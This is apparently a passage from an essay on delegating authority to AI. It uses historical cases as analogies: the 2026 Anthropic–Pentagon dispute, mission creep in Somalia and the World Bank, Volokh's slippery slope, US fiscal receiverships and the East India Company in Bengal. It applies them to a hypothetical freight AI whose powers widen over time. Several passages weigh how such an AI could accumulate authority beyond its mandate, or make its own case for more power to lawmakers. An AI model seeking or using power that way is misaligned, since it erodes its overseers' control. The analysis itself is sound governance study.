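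The department needed Claude badly. Until February 2026 no other model was available in the systems it used for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A defence official said the talks were continuing because "we need them and we need them now", as quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic needed the department much less. Its two-year contract was worth up to $200 million and its annual revenue was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), so the contract accounted for less than 1% of revenue a year.

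Emerson's theory would have favoured Anthropic if the contract had been their only connection, but the government had other kinds of power over the company. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments like defence six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

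The ban on contractors resembles Emerson's fourth operation because it threatened to take away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department also looked for other suppliers. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" and explained, "I need redundancy" (Fortune, 2026). The department later signed agreements for classified work with several other companies, partly to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

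The military's dependence on Claude didn't end at once. Fortune reported that the military was still using it in the war on Iran in early March. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed the company's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". In April the government began discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

The courts have disagreed about the government's methods. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), in a case about a designation under a separate law. Anthropic asked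 for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

Anthropic had enough leverage to refuse the department's terms but not to impose its own, and the department took its business elsewhere. The government could harm the company far more than the company could harm it, yet it failed to get the two limits removed.

The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic was trying to influence reserved decisions. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Anthropic replied that military decisions belonged to the department and that its model wasn't reliable enough for the uses it had ruled out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real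 time for any exception. The court found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond those limits on use.

If a buyer has no alternative, a supplier's refusal to sell for one purpose comes close to a veto, whatever the supplier intends. Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the beginning, not added after the department had become dependent. Anthropic also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Both facts suggest that it wasn't trying to exploit the dependence.

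A state would find it harder to get a second freight system than a second language model, because it has only one set of ports and railways. It could still divide the work between two AIs. If one ran all the ports and the other all the railways, either could stop most of the country's cargo, so the state would depend heavily on both. The state would be less dependent on each if they both ran the ports and railways in half the country, because it could send urgent cargo through one half when the AI running the other failed.

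## Mission creep and mandates that stayed narrow

Mission creep is the step-by-step widening of a mandate, usually with the principal's consent. A state could divide its freight between two AIs and still, over the years, give them customs inspections, road building and driver licensing. Unlike leakage, mission creep officially gives the delegate decisions that the principal once reserved for itself.

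The phrase dates from April 1993, when the columnist Jim Hoagland used it in the Washington Post about the international intervention in Somalia.

### How a relief mission became a manhunt

Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. By the following summer, drought and civil war had left an estimated 1.5 million people close to starvation, and armed gangs were stealing the food that aid agencies sent. President George H. W. Bush ordered an airlift in August 1992, and in December he sent troops to protect the deliveries. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole, 2005), an official history for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reports that the UN Secretary-General wanted these troops to disarm every Somali faction. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Joseph Hoar, the regional commander, limited the troops to relief work. By May 1993 food was getting through and starvation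 had almost ended.

A UN force with a much wider task then took over, supported by American troops. In March the Security Council had passed Resolution 814, which called for disarming the clans and rebuilding state institutions. On 5 June militiamen loyal to Mohammed Farah Aideed, a faction leader, killed 24 Pakistani soldiers after an inspection of weapons stores. The next day the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including their arrest. Neither Powell nor his deputy could later recall seeing the final text.

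The UN's envoy, a retired American admiral named Jonathan Howe, issued a warrant for Aideed, offered a $25,000 reward and kept asking Washington for special forces. Hoar, who put the chance of catching Aideed at one in four, opposed sending them, and so did Powell. But in August a mine killed four American soldiers and another wounded four. Powell gave way, warning that otherwise "we are going to be nibbled to death", and 440 troops arrived to hunt Aideed. On 3 October they raided a building in Mogadishu to seize some of Aideed's men, and 18 Americans died in the battle that followed. The Somalis said they had lost 312. President Clinton then decided to withdraw.

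Resolution 814 was one large, deliberate step rather than mission creep, and an American ambassador recalled that his government had coordinated "every phrase, period and comma" of it. The manhunt was closer to mission creep. A committee of second-ranking officials handled most of the policy, and Poole found that they usually discussed short-term tactics without referring to long-term objectives. In September they moved back towards a political settlement, but the commanders in Somalia received no new guidance and the raids continued.

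The US military, the delegate in this case, mostly argued against the wider mandate. A principal can therefore widen a mandate against the delegate's wishes. An AI that did not seek more authority could still end up doing half of the transport ministry's work because officials kept asking it to do more.

### Function creep and spillover

Mission creep gives a delegate new decisions to make, whereas in function creep people put a tool or a set of data to new uses. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. For example, tax inspectors might start searching the freight AI's booking records for undeclared sales. The AI would still decide only which cargo moves when, but the inspectors would be using its records to help them choose whom to investigate.

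An essay from the AI Now Institute argues against treating function creep as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, parliament should decide, before the AI starts collecting the freight records, who may use them.

Spillover is a possible cause of mission creep. The political scientist Ernst Haas introduced the idea in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of how European countries came to govern some industries jointly. Haas argued that once they had integrated one sector, they would meet problems they could solve only by integrating the next. Hart, in *Haas, Ernst B*, gives two conditions for this: the further steps have to promise more benefits, and the governments have to lose more by going back on the original bargain than they would gain by recovering their sovereignty.

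### Coal, steel and the railways

Haas was writing about the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg launched in 1952. Its executive, the High Authority, was supposed to create a common market in coal and steel. But a steelmaker can't compete abroad if the railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so the High Authority could not finish its job without some control over transport. A freight AI would have the same difficulty with customs, because it could schedule every train perfectly and still deliver late if containers waited three days for an inspector.

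In addition to this technical pressure, Haas expected firms and unions that benefited to ask for more integration, and officials at the new institutions to promote it, partly to increase their own powers. According to Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009), Haas at first believed the process would be automatic. He predicted a European political community before the end of the twelve-year transition period in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community (EEC).

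The early evidence seemed to support Haas, since the same six countries had gone from coal and steel to a general common market in a few years. But Alter and Steinberg (2007) argue in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that the Coal and Steel Community was mostly a "paper tiger". Governments kept helping their own steelmakers, often against the rules, and the railways kept charging discriminatory rates. The member states rejected a proposed transport community and gave the EEC weaker means of enforcement than the High Authority had. In 1959, with coal prices falling, the High Authority asked the member states to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas, but France, West Germany and Italy refused.

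The wider prediction stopped holding in 1965, when President Charles de Gaulle began a French boycott that paralysed the EEC for months. By the mid-1970s Haas was calling his theory "obsolete". Scholars revived it when integration picked up in the mid-1980s, but without the claim that one step leads automatically to another. The Coal and Steel Community never expanded beyond coal and steel. It helped to manage the decline of European steelmaking, and its treaty expired in 2002.

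The governments could refuse the High Authority because refusing did them little harm. Alter and Steinberg point out that the shortages it was meant to manage never arrived, and that most national steel industries sold mainly at home. A parliament whose cities depended on the freight AI for food would find it harder to refuse a request for control of customs.

### The World Bank

The governments that founded the World Bank in 1944 wanted it to lend for postwar reconstruction and then for development in poor countries. It first financed railways, roads, ports and power plants. In 1973 its president, Robert McNamara, committed it to fighting rural poverty. During the debt crisis of the 1980s it lent to governments that promised economic reforms, and in the 1990s it added work on the environment, corruption and the rebuilding of the Balkans.

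Both success and failure widened the World Bank's mandate. People often explain this kind of growth by success, since a body that does one job well gets requests to do others. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, wrote in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001) that its skilled staff and strong finances made every interested party want to use it for its own purposes. But when the Bank's rural projects in Africa went badly, its researchers concluded that development also required stronger governments, better schooling and more participation by the poor, and the Bank took on those tasks.

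Limiting the Bank to "development" did little to stop its mission creep. The Bank's staff learned to describe social goals as necessary for a country's growth. They recommended educating girls in Pakistan because it would bring "the highest economic returns", which let them avoid the political argument over women's education. Almost anything worth doing helps an economy somehow, so almost anything could count as development. "Keep the country's freight moving" would be just as loose a mandate, because road repairs, fuel taxes and strike laws all affect freight.

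Each new programme also acquired supporters who resisted cuts. Einhorn wanted the Bank to hand some tasks to other bodies, such as judicial reform to an organisation staffed by lawyers and judges. Instead, by 2023 its president described a mission with five main categories and 18 subdivisions, according to *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS attributes such growth partly to changes in what the Bank's shareholder governments want. The Bank answers to those governments, so much of its mission creep came from its own principals. A freight AI's role might grow in the same way if it answered to several ministries, each able to add a task and none with a reason to remove one.

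### Central banks after 2008

During the financial crisis, central banks took on new work mainly because nobody else could do it in time. On 16 September 2008, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that was about to fail. Congress didn't vote on the loan. Two weeks later, the House of Representatives rejected the first version of a rescue plan for the banks. Central banks later bought large amounts of government bonds, and the Federal Reserve's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion before the crisis to about $4.5 trillion by the end of 2014.

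Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries in *Unelected Power* (2018) that central bankers may have become "overmighty citizens". Part of the problem is that politicians can put off hard decisions about taxes and spending if they expect the central bank to rescue the economy, and the longer they wait, the more the country needs the central bank.

Tucker thinks an independent body may have several jobs if they are closely connected, if lawmakers set a clear goal for each, and if none involves major choices about who in society gains and who loses. Tucker also wants lawmakers to decide in advance what the body may do in a crisis and who has to approve anything further.

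Congress made some of these decisions afterwards. In 2010 it barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to rescue a single firm and required the Treasury secretary to approve any emergency lending programme. Parliament could make such decisions about freight in advance. If a flood cut the main railway line, the government might ask the AI to ration fuel as well as move it, because no ministry could draw up a plan overnight. An existing law could allow this for 30 days and then return the decision to the energy ministry, provided the ministry had used that time to prepare.

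### An agency that stayed with the post

David Mitrany, a British scholar, thought that technical bodies could keep to technical work. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed an approach called functionalism, in which countries would build peace by creating a separate international agency for each practical task. The task would determine the agency's powers, so a railway agency would have authority only over railways. Haas kept the idea of starting with practical tasks but, as Niemann and Schmitter explain, paid much more attention to the ambitions of institutions and interest groups.

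The Universal Postal Union supports Mitrany fairly well, because after 150 years its work is still about the post. Twenty-two countries founded it in 1874 so that a letter could cross borders under one set of rules, instead of a separate treaty for each of the 231 pairs of countries. The union soon added parcels and money orders, but through separate agreements that each country could choose whether to join.

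The Universal Postal Union has been drawn into political disputes. Its members expelled South Africa over apartheid, and in 2018 the United States announced that it would leave because the union's rates made it very cheap to send small packages from China. The United States stayed after the members agreed in 2019 to let countries set more of their own rates. Governments brought both disputes into the postal system, but the union's staff didn't gain a say over trade policy or race relations.

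The union's structure helps explain this. Member governments write the rules at a congress every few years, and national postal services carry the letters and collect the postage. The permanent office in Bern decides little and has almost nothing it could withhold. A country could set up its freight AI as a similar coordinator, proposing common standards to ports and railways run by people. The AI would be unlikely to outgrow that role, but it also couldn't do most of the planning parliament wanted it for.

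A delegate with more power can still decline to use it for something new. In 2023 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker" and that using its tools to promote a greener economy would require explicit legislation. Developers could likewise train a freight AI to refer any request outside its mandate to parliament. This would stop ministers from widening the mandate casually, though parliament could still widen it.

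### The slippery slope, premise by premise

A critic of the freight plan might accept that an AI would run the trains well and still oppose it because of what could come next. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Parliament gives an AI control of freight, which is a good decision on its own.
2. Once the AI runs freight, handing it customs inspections becomes cheaper or more attractive.
3. Some people who would have opposed this at the start now support it, and there are enough of them to change the result.
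4. The same thing happens after each new grant.
5. The AI therefore ends up with powers that parliament would have refused if someone had proposed them all at once.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where one decision, A, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, B. Even if there is a logical distinction between A and B, A can lead to B when the people who vote later don't draw that distinction.

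Volokh shows how the second and third premises can be true even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a city is considering cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think the cameras cost too much. If the city proposed cameras with face recognition straight away, support would be

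0.7 × 60% = 42%,

and the plan would fail. Cameras alone would get

0.7 × (20% + 60%) = 56%,

which Volokh assumes is enough. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs very little, so all of the 60% support it and it passes. The 14% who voted for cameras but dislike face recognition have helped to bring about the result they least wanted. They also can't easily undo it, because the people who objected to the cost have no further reason to vote against the cameras.

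The freight system would lower costs in the same way. It would already track every container and hold the records of what each shipper had sent, which is much of what a customs service needs. Other mechanisms that Volokh describes could add to the pressure:

- People may assume that a policy is sensible because it is already law. If an AI decides which trucks may enter a port, letting it decide which ones to search may look like a small extension.
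- They may give the policy credit for something else. If delays fall because trade is slow that year, the AI could still get the praise.
- The first decision can change who has political power. As human dispatchers retire and nobody replaces them, the group most likely to oppose the AI gets smaller.
- A compromise can be a nuisance to run. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the article, notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to apply. If the AI had to refer every suspicious container to an officer who nearly always agreed with it, both the port and the officer might ask parliament to drop the rule.

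The fourth premise is the weakest. If each of five further grants had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of each grant could rise as the AI's opponents lost strength, or fall if a bad accident alarmed the public. In the case of the Coal and Steel Community, almost the first attempt at expansion was refused. So the argument gives parliament good reason to worry about customs, but much less reason to believe that the AI will one day run the courts.

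### Where a principal could stop

Volokh disputes the claim that a society that can stop now can also stop later, because "there's a different 'we' involved". For example, members of parliament who want an AI to run only freight will not control whether their colleagues vote in five years to let it run customs too.

They could reject the first premise and vote against the freight plan, but then they would lose its benefits. If enough of them voted no, parliament would turn down a plan that most members thought was good. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency".

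Parliament could weaken the second premise by keeping the next step difficult. In the camera example, the city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Similarly, parliament could require that the freight system be built without any connection to customs databases and that it delete old bookings. This would be less effective with AI than with cameras, because a capable AI might need only a few days to write the missing software.

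A legal barrier addresses the third premise. If the city's charter had required a two-thirds majority for face recognition, 60% support would not have been enough. Such a rule can also help the original plan, because people who fear the second step can support the first with less worry. Parliament could also agree at the start on who will judge the freight trial and what they will measure, so that the AI doesn't get credit for a year that just happened to be quiet.

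These protections are all easiest to get before the first vote. In the camera example, support is only 42% without the 14%, so their votes decide whether the city gets any cameras. They could demand the two-thirds rule in return for those votes, which nobody will need once the cameras are up.

### When widening is a legitimate choice

A wider mandate isn't necessarily a failure. The six governments that created the EEC negotiated a new treaty that plainly went beyond coal and steel, and their parliaments ratified it. Britain moved bank supervision out of the Bank of England in 1998, found after the financial crisis that the new arrangement had worked badly, and passed a law that returned supervision to the Bank in 2013. In both cases the people deciding knew what they were handing over and could have refused.

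Informed consent to widening an AI's mandate would be harder to get. If members of parliament learned how well the AI ran freight only from the AI and its developer, they would be relying on the AI's own case for giving it more to do. They would also have little choice about customs if the last experienced customs officers had already left. Parliament's agreement would mean much more if inspectors independent of the developer reviewed the AI's work and the customs service could still do the job itself.

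People also pay less attention to small changes than to large ones. Volokh points out that this is often reasonable, because voters and legislators have limited time. He adds that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step of a long series. This inattention becomes a problem when individually harmless steps add up to a harmful change.

Suppose ten ministries each give the AI one new power, and each saves 2 units of money a year. No power does any harm alone, but any two together let the AI do something that neither allows alone. An AI that both schedules and inspects trucks, for instance, can punish a haulier with endless searches. Suppose each pair of powers costs the country 0.5 units a year. Ten powers save 20 units, but they form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs, which cost 22.5. The country is worse off, although every ministry reported truthfully that its own power saved money and was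 harmless alone. Anyone counting the pairs would have stopped at four or five powers, because the sixth saves 2 units and creates five new pairs that cost 2.5.

Each ministry approved one grant of authority to AI, but nobody decided that AI should hold all ten. Parliament could prevent this by making all the grants expire on the same day, so that it has to vote on them together. It would also need to keep enough inspectors and dispatchers to take over the work covered by any grant it doesn't renew.

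## Control of a country's finances: eleven cases and Bengal

Ecuador let an American run its customs service in the late 1920s, then took the power back with a new constitution. The Dominican Republic made a similar arrangement in 1905, and by the end of 1916 an American naval officer was governing the country. These cases are a closer match for putting an AI in charge of economic management than the World Bank or a postal union is, because in each a government handed over part of its finances and meant to keep the rest.

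In a receivership, an outsider collects a debtor's income, pays the creditors from it and passes on what is left. *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities* (Arroyo and Maurer, 2013) studies the receiverships that the United States set up in eight Latin American countries from 1905 onwards. The United States also had one in Liberia, which the paper leaves out of its statistics for lack of data. American officials believed that corrupt tax collectors left these governments short of money and therefore unstable. They expected that an outsider with no local friends to reward would collect more. The government could then borrow cheaply, pay for public services and have no reason to default or to seize foreigners' property.

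The Americans took over Cuba's whole government, so the case is no test of whether a mandate over finance stays within finance. A rebellion broke out in 1906 after the president's fraudulent re-election, and an American governor, Charles Magoon, ran the country until January 1909. Even with that much power, Magoon kept the peace by handing out government jobs with no duties, much as Cuban politicians had done.

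In the other seven countries, a national government stayed in office and the Americans received powers over its money.

| Country | Who asked | What the Americans received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, 1905 | The Dominican president | Customs, and a veto on new debt and tariff changes | Control of spending from 1914, military occupation from 1916 |
| Nicaragua, 1911 | A new government, after the US had overthrown the previous one | Customs, but not tariff rates | No gain in revenue; US marines supported the government |
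| Haiti, 1915 | The US, after landing marines | Customs, supervision of the budget, public health and a new police force | Occupation until 1934 |
| Panama, 1918 | The US, after Panama misspent a railway loan | Control of the treasury | The government evaded the controls, and Washington gave up in 1925 |
| Peru, 1921 | The Peruvian president | Customs, and a right to be consulted on financial policy | Officials disobeyed the receiver, who left in 1924 |
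| Bolivia, 1922 | New York banks, with Washington's support, as a condition of a loan | Part of the tax system, with limited power to change rates | Revenue rose, mostly because taxes did |
| Ecuador, late 1920s | A military government that wanted US recognition | Customs, with some say over rates | A new constitution ended the receiver's authority in 1929 |

### The Dominican Republic

In 1904 the Dominican Republic was in its fifth year of civil war. American sugar planters feared for their property, and the US government feared that one side would offer Germany a naval base in return for weapons. The Dominican president, Carlos Morales, wanted Americans to manage the customs houses, but he had to plead with Theodore Roosevelt's administration before it agreed. The US Senate then rejected the deal. The Dominican finance minister suggested going ahead without a treaty, and on 31 March 1905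 a retired American colonel, George Colton, took charge of customs.

Under the original terms, up to 55% of the revenue went to creditors and the Dominican government received the rest. The main purpose was to have someone honest collect the duties, but the terms also required the government to get American approval before borrowing or changing its tariffs.

Colton's staff soon found that they could not collect duties without weapons. Nobody was patrolling the 150-mile border with Haiti, so the Americans recruited 118 armed and mounted Dominicans under five American commanders. They paid the men $300 a year, about three times what a Dominican soldier earned. They also bought four 75-foot patrol boats, each with a rapid-fire gun and an automatic rifle. Two Americans died in a fight with smugglers. A customs service that controls the ports but not the border will lose trade to smugglers, and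 this is the technical pressure that Haas described as spillover.

The receivership also did well in court when importers appealed against assessments. In the first 20 months, the tariff court ruled against the Americans in only one case out of 36. The judges may have been deferring to a powerful foreign government. They may also have had better evidence, because the Americans now sent samples of every cargo to a central office for checking.

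At first the plan seemed to work. Customs revenue rose, and a treaty made the arrangement permanent in 1907. But Arroyo and Maurer think much of the increase came from deterrence. Rebels had been seizing customs houses to pay for their campaigns, and they mostly stopped once American officials and gunboats arrived. The rebels learned to raise money in the countryside instead, and civil war returned in 1912.

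The Americans then asked for more control. In June 1914 President José Bordas Valdés agreed, under pressure, to a financial expert with power over government spending, according to American Foreign Relations' *Wilsonian Missionary Diplomacy*. The next Dominican government objected to the expert in 1915. US marines landed in May 1916 during another revolt, and the president resigned. In June the receivership moved to take over internal taxes as well as customs. The American legation told the US State Department (1916) that the finance minister said he could not authorise this and that the council of ministers protested "categorically".

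By then the receivership had great leverage over the government, because it paid out the money that funded officials' salaries. Customs supplied 56% of government revenue on average in the countries that Arroyo and Maurer studied. Washington refused to recognise the new president, Francisco Henríquez, and the payments stopped. In September, Henríquez made an offer, which the American minister relayed in *Minister Russell to the Secretary of State* (Russell, 1916). If the United States recognised his government and resumed the payments, he would stop obstructing American collection of internal taxes. He would also ask the American president to recommend an officer to reorganise the Dominican armed forces.

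The 1907 treaty gave the Americans no authority over the Dominican army, so the offer is strong evidence of leakage, since control of customs had become a way to get concessions about soldiers. But the money was only part of the pressure, because Henríquez also wanted recognition and marines were already in his country.

The two sides never reached an agreement. On 27 November 1916 the US secretary of state ordered an occupation, military government and martial law (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to Clerk Brewer*, 1916). Captain Harry Knapp of the US Navy proclaimed the occupation two days later. Officials received their pay for June and July on 3 December, according to a telegram to the U.S. State Department (1916). Knapp had ordered that junior employees be paid first, while the senior officials Henríquez had appointed waited for a decision on their status.

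The veto on borrowing had given Washington a legal argument too. By June 1916 the Dominican government had run up more than $15 million in debts without American consent, in breach of the 1907 treaty, according to *United States Occupation Dominican Republic* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1925). Some of the debt came from graft, but some came from unpaid salaries and the cost of fighting rebels. A government in a civil war could hardly avoid such debts, so the treaty had made a breach likely.

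In Haiti, too, American officials used salaries as leverage. In 1920 the American minister suspended the pay of the Haitian president and other senior officials while Washington insisted that they cooperate on legislation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Reports from the Minister in Haiti and the Financial Adviser*. The order was later withdrawn.

### Receivers whom nobody obeyed

In 1921, Peru's president, Augusto Leguía, hired William Cumberland, an economics professor from Minnesota, to run customs. Leguía told the US embassy that he hoped to put an American in charge of every branch of his government. Cumberland had more formal power than Colton. He could rewrite the collection system and propose whom to hire and dismiss. He also got a seat on the central bank's board and a weekly meeting with the president.

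Cumberland's four American assistants were far too few to replace the officials beneath him. Importers went on bargaining with those officials over what they owed. When Cumberland dismissed people, they stayed at work and lived on bribes instead of salaries. One man he fired for taking bribes challenged him to a duel. Cumberland found that members of the Peruvian congress were cashing schoolteachers' pay vouchers and keeping a quarter of the money, and they offered him a share. He left in 1924 to run Haiti's finances.

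In most of the cases of leakage described so far, a delegate had more effective authority than its permissions gave it. Cumberland had less, because he could do little without the cooperation of the people who were supposed to carry out his orders. An AI in his position could compare every customs declaration with the ship's records, and nobody could challenge it to a duel, but it still couldn't remove a dismissed official from behind the counter. It might reasonably ask for its own inspectors or police, and a government that wanted results would be tempted to agree.

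Panama's politicians found ways around their American fiscal agent, Addison Ruan. In 1919 President Belisario Porras borrowed $150,000 from the United Fruit Company against the banana tax. He then got a law passed that let the treasury cash payment orders from cabinet ministers without going through Ruan. When the Americans protested, Porras declared Ruan's office unconstitutional, though he had signed it into law himself. American pressure forced him to back down on that point, but the evasion continued and Ruan resigned. His successor, Walter Warwick, let the government do more or less as it liked. It bought expensive new cars for the president, the cabinet and Warwick.

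Ecuador's government had mainly wanted diplomatic recognition, which the United States had withdrawn after officers seized power in 1925. The new rulers invited an American economist, Edwin Kemmerer, to recommend reforms, and later put William Roddy, who had worked in Nicaragua's receivership, in charge of customs. Washington recognised them in August 1928. The constitution of 1929 took away Roddy's authority, and he stayed on as an adviser. The mandate ended easily because Ecuador already had the recognition it wanted, and no troops arrived to restore Roddy's powers.

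### Whether the receiverships raised revenue

Arroyo and Maurer compared 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1899 and 1931. Leaving out some details, they estimated

ln F = βR + controls + country effects + year effects + error,

where F is a country's revenue in a given year, and R is 1 if it was under a receivership that year and 0 if it wasn't. The country effects account for lasting differences, such as Haiti's being poorer than Argentina. The year effects account for events that hit every country at once, and the controls include import and export prices.

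With these controls, customs revenue under a receivership was about two-thirds lower than the model would otherwise predict (β = −1.11, and e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33). Total revenue was about 61% lower (β = −0.94).

A receivership might only look harmful if countries accepted one when their revenue was already collapsing. Arroyo and Maurer tested this in several ways:

- They added each country's revenue trend over the three years before its receivership. The result barely changed.
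- They used instruments, which are things that make a receivership more likely but should not otherwise affect revenue. Theirs were the sailing distance to New York, new loans from American banks, and American investments in mines, oil or plantations. The estimated effect was still negative.
- They checked whether trade with the United States had fallen, since less trade would mean less to tax. They found no significant drop.

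These tests support the direction of the result better than its size. With sailing distance as the instrument, β for total revenue is −5.07, which would mean that a receivership cuts a government's income by more than 99%. None of the countries lost anywhere near that much. The instruments are also questionable, because a new loan or a shorter sea route could change revenue directly.

The histories of the individual countries suggest that the receiverships mostly failed to raise revenue. Revenue did rise in Bolivia, but the Americans there could change tax rates. Changes to mining taxes and a large one-off payment from the formation of a new mining company accounted for 69% of the increase in 1923 and 1924. Audits of the big firms brought in only 2.4% of what the commission collected up to 1930.

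Arroyo and Maurer's explanation is that foreign officials disrupted the informal arrangements these governments relied on and put nothing effective in their place. If so, a delegate can do its own job badly and still gain power over other decisions, as the Dominican receivership did after its early success.

### Egypt and three debtors that kept their independence

European creditors had used similar arrangements since the 1870s. *Resistance vs Cooperation* (Tunçer, 2015) compares those in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Serbia and Greece. Creditors' control helped all four governments borrow more cheaply. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, but none of the other three lost its independence through financial control.

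Egypt had borrowed heavily to modernise, and its ruler, the Khedive Ismail, could no longer pay by April 1876. The powers of the foreign officials then grew in stages:

1. In May 1876 Ismail set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission of creditors' representatives that received certain taxes directly. The government promised not to change those taxes or borrow more without its consent.
2. In November he accepted two controllers, one British and one French. One supervised the government's income, and the other its accounts and debt.
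3. In 1878 a commission of inquiry blamed Egypt's troubles on arbitrary taxes, the lack of a proper budget and forced labour on the Khedive's estates. Ismail agreed to a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works.
4. In 1879 he replaced the foreign ministers with Egyptians. The European powers persuaded the Ottoman sultan, who was formally his overlord, to depose him in favour of his son Tewfik. The controllers returned, now with the right to supervise the whole administration.

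Each step had a financial justification. The creditors wanted to be paid, which required a budget, and a budget required limits on the ruler's spending. This was mission creep, although by 1879 the principal's consent meant very little.

The reforms also made enemies. Army officers lost their jobs to spending cuts, landowners faced higher taxes, and Egyptian officials saw Europeans take senior posts. In 1881 these groups united behind an army colonel, Ahmed Urabi. After riots in Alexandria the following year, Britain invaded because it feared for its bondholders and the Suez Canal. Evelyn Baring, who had been the British controller in 1879, came back as consul-general in 1883 and effectively ruled Egypt until 1907.

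The Ottoman Empire let its creditors run a much larger organisation. From 1881 the Ottoman Public Debt Administration collected taxes on salt, tobacco, alcohol and other goods. At its peak it had about 9,000 employees, more than the empire's own finance ministry. Tunçer's *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation* (2015) points out that the government kept its political sovereignty, but that the Administration still had considerable influence over fiscal and monetary affairs, partly because the government chose to cooperate with it.

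Greece accepted a commission of six foreign powers after losing a war with the Ottomans in 1897. In Serbia, bondholders' representatives sat alongside Serbian officials on a board that managed the state's monopolies. Both countries kept their own governments and armies.

Part of the difference may be that none of these three had a single dominant creditor able and willing to take over. If Britain had tried to occupy Constantinople, Russia and France would have had strong reasons to resist. Egypt also had several creditor nations, but France declined to join the invasion in 1882 and nobody stopped Britain. Even after the invasion, the other creditor nations limited what Britain could do. France refused to let Britain reduce the powers of the Caisse, so Baring had to work around a commission that had originally restricted the Khedive.

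### The diwani of Bengal

The Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India around 1700, deliberately kept financial and military power apart. In each province, the governor held the nizamat, which covered defence, public order and criminal justice. Another official, the diwan, held the diwani, the power to collect revenue. The emperor appointed both, and the diwan could send money to the capital without consulting the governor. A governor who wanted to rebel would therefore have soldiers but no independent control of the taxes that paid them.

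This system depended on a strong emperor. As the empire weakened in the eighteenth century, Bengal's governors, the nawabs, became largely independent and made the diwan their subordinate. According to Banglapedia's *Diwani*, this broke the imperial rules, but the emperors were too weak and poor to send a diwan of their own.

The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, defeated one nawab of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and replaced him with an ally. In October 1764, at Buxar, it beat another nawab, who had allied with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam. In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, and the nawab 5.3 million for his household and the costs of government, and would keep the remaining revenue.

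Formally, this restored the old division, in which the nawab controlled defence and justice and the Company controlled revenue. But Robert Clive, the Company's governor, appointed Muhammad Reza Khan as deputy in both offices. Marshall (1988), in *The new regime*, calls the nawab's independence a "fiction", which the Company preserved for its own convenience, for instance in its dealings with other Europeans. Events since 1757 had left the nawabs unable to take any military or political action on their own.

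Clive left in 1767, and Reza Khan's influence declined without his support. Company officials enriched themselves through private trade, the economy collapsed, and a terrible famine followed in 1769 and 1770. In 1772 the Company's directors in London decided that the Company would run the revenue administration itself. The governor, Warren Hastings, dismissed Reza Khan and put Company men in charge.

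The East India Company's power in Bengal seems to have led to its right to collect taxes there, rather than resulted from it. Shah Alam had just lost a war to the Company when he granted that right, and *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that he had no control over the provinces whose revenue he was granting. The Company could have taken much of the money anyway, but the grant made its position legal. The documents alone make Bengal look like the clearest example of leakage in history, because the Company ruled much of India within a few decades of receiving the grant.

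### Whether the mandate was a source of power or a sign of it

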